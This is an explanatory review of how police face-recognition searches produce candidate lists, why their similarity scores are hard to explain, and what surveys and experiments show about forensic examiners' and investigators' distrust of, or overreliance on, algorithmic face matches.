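# Explainability of AI forensic findings and investigators' reliance on face-recognition matches

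## How a face search names a suspect and what it leaves unexplained

Facial recognition software compares images of faces and measures how alike they are. Police use it mainly to identify unknown people, such as a man on a shop's security camera or a detainee without documents. The software searches a database of known faces, often custody photographs, and returns the people who most resemble the unknown face, each with a number for the degree of resemblance. It gives no reason for the number, but the investigator, the police officer who runs the case, still has to decide what to do with the result.

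Many researchers think it would help if the software gave a reason for its match, and methods for supplying such reasons are called "explainable AI". It is less clear whether people rely on algorithms too little or too much. Forensic examiners, who are trained to compare faces, fingerprints and other traces and may testify about them, tend to report that they are reluctant to rely on algorithms. But experiments and several wrongful arrests suggest that some people accept a machine's match too readily. Understanding either problem requires knowing what the software computes and what it leaves out.

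### From probe to lead

Face recognition has two uses, verification and identification. XAIface's *Progress report on influencing factors and models (v2)*, from a European research project on explaining these systems, describes them with the questions "Are you who you say you are?" and "Who are you?" Verification checks a claimed identity through a one-to-one comparison between a new image and a single stored one, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. A police search is identification, which is one-to-many. Nobody has claimed an identity, so the system compares the unknown face with everyone in the database, and each person in it is another opportunity for a false match.

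The search starts from the probe, the image of the unknown person. A detection program finds the face and locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose and mouth. An alignment step then shifts, turns and scales the face so that these landmarks fall in standard positions. The resulting crop can be very small. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) describes a move over the years from inputs of 256 by 256 pixels to 112 by 112.

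A neural network turns the crop into an embedding (vendors often say "template"), a list of typically hundreds of numbers. The system has already done the same for every face in the gallery, the database of known people, so the search compares these lists rather than the pictures. Developers train the network on photographs labeled by identity, adjusting it until embeddings of one person's images are close together and those of different people are far apart. The largest public training set that Kim and colleagues list has 42 million images of 2 million people. Developers don't write rules for what the network should look at, so the embedding contains whatever helped to tell the people in the training photographs apart.

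"Close together" has a precise meaning here. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the embedding of the probe and $\mathbf{v}$ that of a gallery face, each with $n$ numbers, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$
\cos\theta=\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{u}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}
=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i^2}}
$$

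The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, the toy embeddings $\mathbf{u}=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $\mathbf{v}=(0.8,\,0.6)$ both have length 1, so the denominator is 1 and the cosine is $0.48+0.48=0.96$. The similarity score is this cosine or some rescaling of it.

The score's scale differs from vendor to vendor, and the score is not the probability that the two faces belong to one person, so an officer who sees only the number learns almost nothing about how strong the match is. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives several products' scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 algorithm from Idemia returned 6803.72, and a 2025 algorithm from Paravision returned 0.4118. Both are strong matches, because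 fewer than one in two million comparisons between different people score that high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC returned 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score, but it was a failed match because about one in 500 comparisons between different people reach that value.

The system's owner turns a score into a decision by picking a threshold, and any score at or above it counts as a match. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold. A higher threshold lowers that rate but makes the system miss more true matches, so choosing the threshold is a policy decision.

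Police investigations mostly run face searches without a minimum similarity score, or threshold. In NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), the agency's large public test of one-to-many search, the setting for crime-scene photographs is a threshold of zero with a list length that the user requests. The search returns a candidate list of the gallery faces that rank as most similar to the probe photograph. Grother shows an example with eight candidates whose scores fall from 3.142 to 0.016. A threshold of 3.0 would have kept only the top candidate, but with a threshold of zero, all eight go to a human reviewer.

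Human review is therefore supposed to be part of every investigative search. The International Association for Identification (IAI) calls the people who routinely do this work "Facial Reviewers", and in NIST's scheme they refer possible hits to examiners. The investigator should then receive an investigative lead, which may direct further inquiry but does not count as an identification. In its June 2022 *Position on Facial Recognition and Facial Comparison*, the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), an American standards body, said that police should treat candidates only as leads and do other investigative work before any arrest.

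### An invented search of ten million faces

The following case is invented, to keep the arithmetic simple. A police force searches a gallery of 10 million people with a threshold at which the false match rate is one in a million. The expected number of innocent people above the threshold is

$$
10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10 .
$$

With a false match rate of one in a million, a search that makes ten million comparisons returns about ten wrong names, whether or not the perpetrator is in the gallery. If the perpetrator is in the gallery and clears the threshold, the search also returns the correct name. The one-in-a-million rate describes a single comparison, so it doesn't make any returned name a near-certain match, although it can sound that way.

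Removing the threshold makes things worse in one respect, because the search then always returns candidates, even when the perpetrator is not in the gallery. NIST notes that when a search returns a fixed number of candidates, it produces false candidates 100% of the time for anyone who is not in the gallery. The top-ranked innocent person will also tend to look like the perpetrator, since they ranked first for resemblance among ten million, and the reviewer then has to tell that person's face apart from the probe.

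A real false match rate is also an average over comparisons with very different chances of a false match. Grother shows results for men aged 20 to 35 from one algorithm at a fixed threshold, with a nominal rate of 0.00003, or about one in 33,000. The rate was about one in 24,000 when both men were born in Poland and about one in 1,550 when both were born in Ghana. Twins and siblings push scores up because they look alike. Very small images also push scores up, though the reason is less obvious. In another of Grother's examples, a face of 32 by 24 pixels got a high score against a different person.

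Face-search software can be very accurate under good conditions. In NIST's 2019 test, the two best algorithms searched mugshots against a gallery of 12 million people and left the right person out of the top 50 results in fewer than 0.1% of searches. That figure covers only searches for people who were in the gallery, using photographs taken in police custody. According to Grother's 2026 summary, a face search will succeed if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored photograph is not too old, and the probe image is free of manipulation and serious quality problems. An investigator with a blurred frame from a street camera often cannot tell which of these conditions hold.

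### Numbers without names, and models without access

A reviewer who asks why candidate number one scored so high can get an exact but narrow answer. The cosine is a sum, so one can print every term $u_i v_i$ and see which were largest. But the 217th number in an embedding does not stand for the width of the nose or anything else a person could name. According to SWGDE, anatomical features such as the eyes, nose and mouth affect the patterns in these algorithms but do not correspond to them one to one. Kim and colleagues describe the network as blending every visible cue (scars, expression, age) into one compact list, with features that are "highly discriminative but opaque".

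In the toy example, rotating both embeddings by a quarter turn changes $(0.6,\,0.8)$ to $(-0.8,\,0.6)$ and $(0.8,\,0.6)$ to $(-0.6,\,0.8)$. Every number changes, but the cosine is still $0.48+0.48=0.96$. The same holds for embeddings with hundreds of numbers and for any rotation, provided the whole gallery is rotated the same way. The score depends only on the angles between embeddings, so the comparison doesn't require any single number to have a meaning.

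The score also depends on factors other than whose face it is. XAIface groups these into image quality (lighting, pose, resolution, compression, something covering part of the face), changes in the person (ageing, expression, make-up, surgery) and the design of the model. Because one score combines them all, a low score can come from two different people or from a poor image of the same person. This is why, as NIST warns, algorithms are not built to exclude anybody.

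Secrecy is a separate obstacle to explaining a match. Vendors submit their algorithms to NIST as compiled libraries, so the agency can measure their output but cannot see how they produce it. NIST calls the embeddings "proprietary opaque binary data". Their size ranged from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes, which suggests that vendors differ on how many numbers to use to represent a face. Vendors also do not disclose their training images.

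People often use "black box" for both obstacles, secrecy and the difficulty of interpreting a network, but the two need different remedies. If a court ordered a vendor to hand over its code, a defence expert would have a complete description of the network but still not know what its numbers represent. The same is true of academic models whose weights anyone can download. If the vendor's model were secret but simple, disclosure would be enough to explain it. Even when a network can't be interpreted, disclosure has a large benefit because it lets outsiders run the network on images they choose and count its mistakes.

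### How an examiner compares two faces

A trained examiner comparing the same two images works in the opposite way, from named parts of the face to a conclusion. This method is called morphological analysis. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), a body of practitioners, wrote guidelines for it that later standards have taken up. The *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022), one such standard from OSAC, the US committees that approve forensic standards, makes it the primary method at every level of rigour, from a quick check at a border post to a comparison for court.

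In morphological analysis, the examiner goes through the face feature by feature. The 2018 edition of the feature list from ASTM, a standards organisation, refers to FISWG's list and has three levels. Facial components are the large features, such as the nose or ear. Component characteristics are their details, such as the nostrils or ear lobes, and characteristic descriptors are the finer details of those. The 2026 edition of ASTM's *Standard Practice for Facial Image Comparison Feature List for Morphological Analysis* says that practitioners "shall" use the list wherever the features are visible. Scars, marks and tattoos can be very important. OSAC forbids measuring distances and angles on photographs for these purposes because it gives inconsistent results and may mislead.

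The comparison is part of a procedure called ACE-V, short for analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification. The examiner first analyses each image to decide whether it is good enough to use, then compares the images and weighs their similarities and differences to form an opinion. For verification, a second examiner reviews that opinion or repeats the analysis. Agencies may leave out steps in less formal work, and verification is rare in quick checks.

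Encyclopedia.pub reproduces a facial comparison chart in the format the South African police use for court. It shows two photographs with numbered features, marked blue if similar and red if dissimilar. The chart marks skin colour red, with the comment that the lighting differs, and skin texture blue. A defence expert can look at the same two patches of skin and disagree.

OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Image Comparison Documentation* (2024), a proposed standard, lists what an examiner should document: the features visible in each image, the opinion and the basis for it, the scale used to express it, and the result of any verification. If there was a database search, the examiner should also record the algorithm's vendor and version, the number of candidates, and the rank of the candidate in question. These records would explain the examiner's opinion but not why the algorithm ranked the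 candidate where it did.

The examiner's reasons are not a gold standard. *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics* (Phillips and Przybocki, 2020) cites work by Rice and colleagues in which people did not know which facial features are critical for recognising someone. An examiner may sincerely write "ear lobes" but have based the opinion on something else. OSAC also wants reports to disclose where no citable measurements of performance exist, which suggests that such measurements are sometimes missing. The written comparison still contains claims about the images that somebody else can check.

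### Three things that people call an explanation

An investigator, a vendor and a defence lawyer who ask for an explanation of a face match may want different things. They may want to know what in the two images made the score high. A saliency map, which is a heat map of the face regions that raised or lowered the score, is meant to show this. They may instead want to know what kind of network the model is, who trained it on which images, and what it generally responds to. Or they may want to know how often similar results from similar images are right. Error rates and likelihood ratios both address this. A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a finding is if the images show one person than if they show two.

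A good answer to one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. A heat map may correctly show that the area around the eyes drove the score, but not how many of the ten million people in the gallery have eyes that would have had the same effect. A track record gives some indication of that, but it can be excellent even when nobody knows what the network looked at in this pair. Documentation of the training data and tests is useful for deciding whether to buy a system, but it does not cover individual decisions. Zocholl, Stampouli and colleagues acknowledge this limit in *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement* (2025).

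Phillips and Przybocki, both at NIST, set out four principles that an explainable face recognition system should meet:

- **Explanation.** The system delivers evidence or a reason for every decision. The reason need not be correct, or even make sense.
- **Interpretable.** The intended users understand the explanation and can do their work with it. Different groups of users may need different ones.
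- **Explanation Accuracy.** The explanation describes how the system really came to its result.
- **Knowledge Limits.** The system gives results only under the conditions for which its makers designed and tested it, and flags other cases.

Explanation Accuracy, which much of the later literature calls faithfulness, is the most important of the four principles here. An explanation is accurate if it describes how the system reached its decision, whether or not the decision was right. If a system names the wrong person, an accurate explanation shows how it arrived at that name. A correct decision can also come with a plausible but false explanation. The two authors give the example of a system that recognises a car and cites its size and four wheels, when the real reason was that the object looked like a particular car in the training set. No user could detect this by asking whether the reason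 is plausible. In 2020 they knew of no established way to measure explanation accuracy, and they found no significant effort in the face recognition literature to meet any of the four principles.

The Knowledge Limits principle bears most directly on the candidate list. Under it, a system designed for frontal faces should decline to compare two faces in profile and alert the operator. A search that always fills its list does neither unless something else checks the probe image first. Without that check, it would return ranked names even for a 32-by-24-pixel face.

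### Who needs which explanation

Phillips and Przybocki also sketch how the explanation people need varies with their role and the time available. An officer in an active situation, deciding whether to bring someone in for questioning, needs only minimal support for the match. A detective building a case for an arrest needs more. Jurors may need to hear in lay terms how the system has performed in similar and dissimilar situations. A convict preparing an appeal may want to examine every detail of the finding. The sketch is reasonable but untested, and the officer's place in it is debatable because the officer acts first, with the least explanation.

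Zocholl and colleagues, who work at the Innovation Lab of Europol, the European Union's police agency, apply the same idea to police, courts and the people a system affects. Officers and affected people may both want an individual result explained, but they have different background knowledge and need different content in a different form. For police, Zocholl and colleagues recommend simple explanations in ordinary language with a single numerical measure. An affected person needs enough information to challenge the decision. Lawyers and judges also have to understand the system, and a one-line summary for a patrol officer is unlikely to be enough for them. The article is a policy review, so Zocholl and colleagues argue for these differences without measuring them. They acknowledge that no known explanation method is guaranteed to reflect fully how a model works, and that a convincing explanation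 can lead people to accept a wrong result. They still think that not using such methods is the greater risk.

The most useful example from Zocholl and colleagues is a camera system that picks people out of a crowd for an identity check. An explanation helps an innocent person flagged by mistake much more than a correctly flagged fugitive, who already knows why the police stopped him. They infer from this that more accurate systems reduce the need for explanations. Greater accuracy does reduce the total number of people who would benefit from one, but an officer making a stop does not yet know whether the person is the fugitive or an innocent person, and would need the explanation to work in both cases.

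## Surveys and interviews on why forensic examiners discount algorithmic results

Whether an explanation helps the people who receive a face match depends partly on what they already think of such results. The most detailed evidence about forensic examiners comes from fingerprint examiners, who work much as face examiners do. Both compare two images by eye, follow the ACE-V procedure, and often start with candidates from a database search. Fingerprint examiners have also argued for years about whether statistics belong in their conclusions.

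### A survey of 301 fingerprint examiners

Swofford, Cole and King (2021), in *Mt. Everest—we are going to lose many*, asked fingerprint examiners about probabilistic reporting, in which the examiner explicitly acknowledges some probability that a different person left the print. Traditional categorical reporting puts each comparison into a category such as "identification" or "exclusion", usually implying certainty.

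The researchers invited about 1,700 members of the IAI and collected answers in August and September 2018. They received 301 usable responses, a rate of 17.7%. Most respondents worked in the United States, 84% had testified in court, and the average experience was 16.5 years. The invitation warned that the survey would take about an hour, so people with strong views may have been more willing to respond. The percentages therefore may not represent the profession as a whole.

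Of the 247 respondents who supplied the wording they use in their reports, 241 (98%) gave wording that Swofford and colleagues classed as categorical rather than probabilistic. Thirty respondents believed their wording was probabilistic, but 26 of them were wrong by the researchers' definition.

Of the 265 categorical reporters who answered the question, 154 (58%) considered a shift to probabilistic language inappropriate, 85 considered it appropriate and 26 were neutral. The headline figure of two-thirds opposed excludes the neutral respondents, which raises the share to 64%. Of the 85 supporters, 36 added reservations to their answers.

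The survey collected reasons in two ways, and the results differed. When respondents saw a list of possible objections, 79% agreed that defence attorneys would exploit probabilistic language to create reasonable doubt, and 79% agreed that judges or jurors would not understand it. Sixty-nine percent expected investigators not to know how to interpret it, 48% thought a probabilistic conclusion too weak, and 44% said they did not understand probability well enough to testify about it. Only 15% feared for their IAI certification, even though the IAI had threatened from 1979 to 2010 to revoke the certification of members who testified to a merely probable identification.

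When the 154 opponents gave reasons in their own words, confusion among jurors was still the most common (36 mentions). The next most common were that the statistical models were not ready (26) and that such language undersells the evidence (23). The researchers coded only two answers under exploitation by the defence. The 79% figure for the worry about defence attorneys came from a list of objections that the researchers had written from what they had heard at conferences and online, and it is easy to agree with a worry that somebody else has put into words. The figure shows that the worry is widespread, but it is weak evidence that it makes examiners oppose the change.

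Fourteen of those who opposed reporting probabilities thought that an examiner can eliminate uncertainty, leaving none to report. One of them wrote that "it's 100% or I wouldn't call it a ident". Eighteen other opponents said that nobody can put numbers on fingerprint comparison, in some cases because it is too subjective.

Swofford and colleagues conclude that respondents worried less about whether probabilistic reporting is scientifically wrong than about what lawyers and jurors would do with it. The researchers also suspect that respondents who cite "juror confusion" sometimes mean jurors would give the conclusion less weight than the examiner thinks it deserves. One respondent's complaint about "watering down our testimony" fits that reading.

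None of this measures distrust of software, because an examiner can report probabilistically without any algorithm, just by not claiming that a named person is the source of a print. When 177 categorical reporters described probabilistic reporting in their own words, only two mentioned reliance on technology. The survey is still relevant to algorithms because forensic algorithms usually produce a probability or a likelihood ratio. For example, FRStat, a program that the US Army's crime laboratory announced in 2017, scores the similarity of the features that an examiner has marked on two prints. It then estimates how often prints from the same source and from different sources would produce such a score. An examiner who objects to probabilities in general would object to FRStat's output however well somebody explained the program.

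### Algorithm aversion in other professions

Swofford and Champod (2021), in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, ask why examiners resist algorithms, a term they use for anything from a simple decision rule to a neural network. They draw most of their answer from psychology and medicine.

The psychologist Paul Meehl started this line of research in 1954 with a review of twenty studies that compared experts' forecasts of outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations with those of statistical formulas. The formulas consistently did better. Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such studies in 2000 and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Clinicians mostly kept trusting their own judgement. Grove and Meehl thought the main cause was poor scientific education, but also listed fear of unemployment and a dislike of computers that compete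 successfully with human minds.

Dietvorst and colleagues later looked for the cause in experiments. Participants earned money for accurate forecasts and could rely on either an algorithm or a human, who was sometimes the participant and sometimes another person. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. In one of the two kinds of task, the humans made nearly twice as much error as the algorithm. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than the alternative. In a follow-up study, participants were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly, though their adjustments often made the forecasts worse.

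Logg and colleagues found the opposite tendency among lay people, who followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person. The tasks included guessing a person's weight from a photograph and forecasting the popularity of songs. The effect was smaller when people chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and when they had expertise. Professionals who make forecasts regularly took less of the algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate. In the 1980s, Arkes and colleagues had similarly found that people with expertise used a helpful decision rule less than others, did worse and felt more confident. Paying participants for accuracy also made them use the rule less.

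Swofford and Champod see no reason to expect forensic examiners to behave differently from other experts, since examiners have expertise, make high-stakes decisions and traditionally rely on subjective judgement. The inference is reasonable, but little of the evidence concerns examiners. Their evidence from forensic science is a study in which practitioners tended to disregard an algorithm in favour of their own judgement, and a list of fears that one trainer had heard from fingerprint examiners. They also treat adoption as settled and ask only how laboratories should do it. Swofford is the first author of the 2018 paper describing FRStat. This background makes it easy to see resistance as an obstacle, when some of it may be justified.

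The result about seeing an algorithm err is hard to apply to face searches. A forecaster eventually learns what happened, but an examiner working on a real case often never learns whether an identification was correct. Yet a candidate list of eight different people contains at least seven wrong names. A user who treats each name as an identification would see the software err in every search, even when it ranks the right person first. This could cause distrust even when the software works as intended, though none of these experiments tested that.

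Logg's results also suggest how examiners could discount algorithms while investigators trust them too much. A detective with no training in face comparison is more like the lay participants, and a face examiner is more like the professionals. If the comparison holds, a survey of examiners is a poor guide to how detectives treat matches sent directly to them.

### Six levels of algorithm use

As a remedy, Swofford and Champod propose introducing algorithms gradually. They adapted a car industry scale for self-driving vehicles, and their version ranges from no use of algorithms to full automation.

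| Level | When the algorithm runs | Basis of the reported conclusion | What settles a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No algorithm | Never, apart from tasks such as database searching | Examiner's opinion | Not applicable |
| 1. Algorithm assistance | After the examiner's opinion, if the examiner wishes | Examiner's opinion | Examiner's discretion |
| 2. Algorithm quality control | After the examiner's opinion, always | Examiner's opinion, supported by the algorithm | Written procedures |
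| 3. Algorithm informed evaluation | Before the examiner's opinion | Algorithm's output, supported by the examiner | Written procedures |
| 4. Algorithm dominated evaluation | In place of an opinion, while a human checks that the use is appropriate | Algorithm's output | Written procedures |
| 5. Algorithm only | Without human involvement | Algorithm's output | Not applicable |

For fingerprints, Swofford and Champod recommend a short trial at Level 1, then a move to Level 2 or 3. Level 1 gives examiners time to get used to the software, but it also lets them ignore the output whenever it contradicts them. From Level 2 upwards, written procedures have to set out what happens when the examiner and the software disagree. Swofford and Champod expect courts to take more interest in the algorithm from Level 3 onwards, because it then helps to form the conclusion.

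A face search's level on the scale depends on how its results are used. Database searching counts as Level 0 because the software only finds candidates and the examiner evaluates them. By that standard, a face search followed by a full morphological comparison is also Level 0. If an officer arrests the top candidate without any comparison, the same search is close to Level 5, regardless of how the department classifies it.

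Levels 1 and 2 also depend on the examiner forming an opinion before the algorithm runs. This is difficult with a face search because the algorithm supplies the candidate. A laboratory could hide the score and rank, but the examiner would still know that the software had picked this person.

Swofford and Champod rely more on control and familiarity than on explanation to make examiners comfortable with algorithms. They still want examiners to understand, at least conceptually, which features an algorithm uses and how its output changes with its input, mainly because a lawyer will ask.

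### What police users want from explanations

*Requirements and Attitudes towards Explainable AI in Law Enforcement* (Herrewijnen et al., 2024) examined the views of Dutch police employees who use a text classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories. In the design of explanations, the employees cared greatly about usefulness and usability, and less about interpretability and understandability. The Netherlands Police helped fund the study.

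The stakes probably matter here. Someone who doubts a text classifier can read the document and see whether the label fits. A face match is harder to check, because although an officer can look at the two photographs, telling similar strangers apart is what examiners train to do. The Dutch result is therefore a good reason to test explanations with the people who will use them, but it is weak evidence that investigators would not care how a face match came about.

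Beer, Mindlin and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing*, watched four German police analysts use a tool that answers questions about burglary predictions. The analysts work with SKALA, which estimates the risk of burglary in individual residential areas. They could ask the tool which factors mattered most or what would have changed the prediction. Most of their comments were positive, but they found some explanations too "scientific", and they separated questions that merely interested them from questions relevant to their work.

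One analyst said an ideal explanation would be that an area has few burglaries because its residents have little money and no expensive watches. That would have been easy to understand but wrong about the model behind the tool, which mostly used the number, timing and concentration of past offences.

The tool explained a substitute for SKALA's actual model, which compliance rules kept the researchers from using. They trained the substitute on historical data and the original model's labels. In some regions, it flagged about half of the areas that SKALA had marked as risky, and SKALA had marked only 22% of the areas it flagged. The analysts still generally regarded the explanations as accurate. With four participants, this is only an illustration, but it shows that a user's approval is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model.

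*Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement* (2025) contrasts the positive attitudes in the Dutch study with work by Dempsey and colleagues, which found mixed views of AI among officers. Beer and colleagues also describe research by Waardenburg and colleagues on predictive policing in the Netherlands, where intelligence officers interpreted the predictions for their users and eventually replaced the predictions with their own. This research shows people discounting an algorithm in their work, which is stronger evidence of hesitation than a stated attitude.

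### How much of this applies to face recognition

Writers on explainable forensics often assume that practitioners distrust AI. Solanke's 2022 article on explainable digital forensics and the 2024 review XAI-CF both assert this distrust without measuring it. Their proposals may still be useful, but neither paper is evidence that this distrust exists.

Specialists in face comparison have objected to automated recognition. *Forensic Facial Comparison* (2021), a review of the field, rejects the idea that it is the ideal way to identify a face, citing high false positive rates, strong racial biases, and a dependence on standardised images that surveillance cameras often cannot supply. These objections are about performance, which explaining an individual match would not change. The review doesn't establish how many examiners share its view. False positive rates also vary widely with the algorithm,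 threshold and image, so they are not always high.

Surveys on facial identification have covered other topics. *Challenges of accreditation in forensic fields* (2024) reports on the working conditions of facial image examiners in Europe. Some respondents from unaccredited units said they had no standard operating procedures and did not hold regular proficiency tests. An examiner in such a unit who prefers personal judgement to an algorithm may have no measured error rate for either. Urquhart and Miranda (2022) use operational officers' experience to draw lessons for live facial recognition, and the Biometrics Institute's *Members' Viewpoints* (2025) collects opinions on police use from its varied membership. Both address how police should use the technology rather than how far an investigator believes a particular match.

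A practitioner session at DFRWS USA 2026, a digital forensics conference, came closer to addressing the question. Casey, Jones and colleagues (2026) asked when examiners can trust a model's output and polled the audience live. The published abstract doesn't include the poll results, but it states the presenters' position that examiners cannot delegate their responsibility to validate results.

Some users also seem to trust algorithmic results too much. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) cites a media investigation that found officers treating face-recognition results as definitive, including an unverified match described as a "100% match". In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), novices trusted automation more after matching faces with its help, and the researchers speculate that professionals who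 regularly use such systems might trust them even more. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (2025), a chapter on police work, defines appropriate reliance as avoiding both stubborn rejection and complacent acceptance.

### Which objections an explanation could answer

"Distrust" covers at least four different complaints, and an explanation would help with some of them much more than others.

Explanations are most useful against the complaint that nobody can check the result. In *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, Swofford and Champod (2022) interviewed fifteen laboratory managers, lawyers, judges and scholars. They describe a divide between people who think algorithms add scientific rigour and people who think opaque tools prevent real scrutiny of the evidence against a defendant. According to *From understanding to justifying* (2024), experts came to accept software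 for interpreting DNA partly because statisticians understand what every parameter in its model represents. The numbers in a face embedding have no such meanings, so an explanation of a face match has to reconstruct how the system produced it, and even a faithful reconstruction would not show whether the match is right.

Examiners also complain that they cannot defend an algorithmic result under cross-examination. A good explanation would help them answer a lawyer who asks how the software works, but it would make uncertainty more visible, and many of the surveyed fingerprint examiners feared that lawyers would exploit any uncertainty. It would give the defence more to question, which is good for the defendant but won't reassure the witness. For the 44% who felt unable to testify about probabilities, training in statistics is the more direct remedy. Whether a court would admit the result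 is a separate legal question.

Some users distrust a tool because they have seen it fail. They need test results that show how often it fails and under what conditions. An explanation could help in individual cases. If it showed that a high score came from a pair of glasses, for example, the user could discard that match without giving up on the software. But a good track record may not restore trust by itself. Most of Dietvorst's participants who saw the algorithm err had also seen that it was better than the human, and the errors still put them off.

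The last complaint is that the software displaces professional judgement. A participant in a predictive-policing study, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), wrote that "you cannot train a system to do policing". Explaining the system better would do little to persuade someone who believes this. Dietvorst's follow-up suggests that such people might accept an algorithm if they kept some control over the result, and Levels 1 and 2 of the forensic scale leave the opinion with the examiner. However, experts with that control can also overrule the software when it is right.

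## Experiments in which people judge faces with unexplained machine advice

Experiments can measure how often people wrongly overrule software or wrongly follow it, which surveys can't. In the experiments below, people compared photographs of strangers while seeing a face-recognition system's verdict ("same person" or "different people"), a similarity score, or both. They received no explanation for the verdict.

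### Accuracy without any advice

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, report that people usually make errors 10 to 20% of the time when comparing two good photographs of strangers' faces side by side. The error rate often exceeds 30% when the photographs vary as much as they do in practice. White and colleagues found in 2014 that passport officers were no more accurate on average than untrained people, and that individual officers ranged from 57% to 95% correct.

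Judging candidate lists is harder still. In a 2015 study, White, Dunn and colleagues used commercial software to find the eight faces most similar to each probe image in a database of millions. Participants picked the right person in only 45% of trials when that person was on the list, and rejected the whole list in only 45% of trials when the person was absent. Both students and passport officers who used such software at work made errors on more than half of the trials.

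Trained specialists do better but still make many errors. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites the 2015 study and a 2023 study by Towler and colleagues for mean error rates of around 30% among professional facial examiners on simulated searches. Individual examiners varied widely, and the images were better than most probe images in criminal cases. Heyer and colleagues found in 2018 that both novices and professional reviewers made more errors as the candidate list grew longer.

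Police forces rely on human reviewers to catch the false candidates that a search without a threshold always returns. A reviewer who gets three lists in ten wrong is unreliable at this, even without any influence from the software's advice.

### How a label moves the decision threshold

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, used a test on paper to measure how machine advice influences people's judgments of faces. They gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland twelve difficult pairs of faces, half showing the same person and half showing two different people. They excluded 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrity faces. The rest rated each of the twelve pairs on a seven-point scale, from "absolutely certain" that the faces belonged to different people to "absolutely certain" that they belonged to the same person.

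Some volunteers saw only pairs of faces. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed either to a computer or to another human. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw the first label and half saw the second, so the labels had no relation to the truth.

Volunteers' answers shifted toward the label they saw, whether it was "same" or "different". When two faces belonged to different people, volunteers wrongly judged them to be the same person 25% of the time with a "same" label, 17% with a "different" label, and 19% with no label. When the faces belonged to one person, volunteers correctly said so 72% of the time with a "same" label and 66% with a "different" label. Overall accuracy barely changed because the labels' helpful and harmful effects roughly cancelled out.

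There are two ways to explain such a change. The label might distract people from the faces, so that they see less, or it might change how much resemblance they require before they say "same". Signal detection theory, a standard model of perceptual decisions, separates the two. If $T$ is the rate of correct "same" answers and $F$ the rate of false ones, then

$$
d' = z(T)-z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(T)+z(F)\right],
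$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, $d'$, is how well a person tells matching pairs from non-matching ones. The criterion, $c$, is how much resemblance the person demands, and a higher value means more reluctance to say "same".

For the "same" label, $z(0.72)=0.58$ and $z(0.25)=-0.67$, which gives a $d'$ of 1.25 and a $c$ of about 0.05. For the "different" label, $d'$ is 1.36 and $c$ is 0.27. Sensitivity ($d'$) did not differ significantly between the labels, but the criterion ($c$) clearly shifted. A reviewer can therefore study the faces as carefully as ever and still require less evidence to call them a match, so telling reviewers to look harder may not remove the bias.

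The shift was moderate, with the average rating moving by 0.39 of a step on the scale, and the difference was significant for six of the twelve pairs. Howard and colleagues describe the shift as a full step, but that applies to the middle of the scale.

The labels moved volunteers' answers by nearly the same amount whether they supposedly came from a human or a computer, even though more volunteers distrusted humans (18%) than computers (8%). Similar shares trusted computers (56%) and other humans (53%) to identify people. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. In this experiment, a verdict attributed to a human had nearly the same effect, which suggests that a second examiner who knows the first one's conclusion is also at risk of bias.

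### Why people with advice do worse than the software alone

Labels that are right half the time represent modern software poorly. Carragher and Hancock ran five experiments with a more realistic system, based on a real neural network that had correctly classified all 168 pairs in a standard face-matching test. They changed its classification of a few pairs, mostly those with scores closest to its threshold, where a real system would be most likely to fail.

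Participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84, either with or without the system's verdicts. In the first experiment, the system was right on 97.6% of pairs. The researchers told participants this figure and asked them to correct the system when they thought it was wrong. The 46 people who didn't see the verdicts stayed at about 75% correct. The 53 who saw them improved from 75.5% to 83.5%, but would have scored 97.6% if they had copied every verdict.

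An average of 83.5% on 84 pairs means about 14 errors remained. The system was wrong on only two pairs, so at most two of those errors could come from accepting a wrong verdict. The other 12 or so came from rejecting a correct one. This looks like algorithm aversion, although some participants may just have been confident about what they saw.

The system's wrong verdicts also misled participants. Accuracy fell from the unaided level by about 15 percentage points on pairs of different people that the system labelled as the same person, and by about 5 points on pairs of the same person that it labelled as different people. These figures come from only four face pairs, but the experiment compared judgments of the same faces with and without the wrong verdict, which many experiments of this kind do not do.

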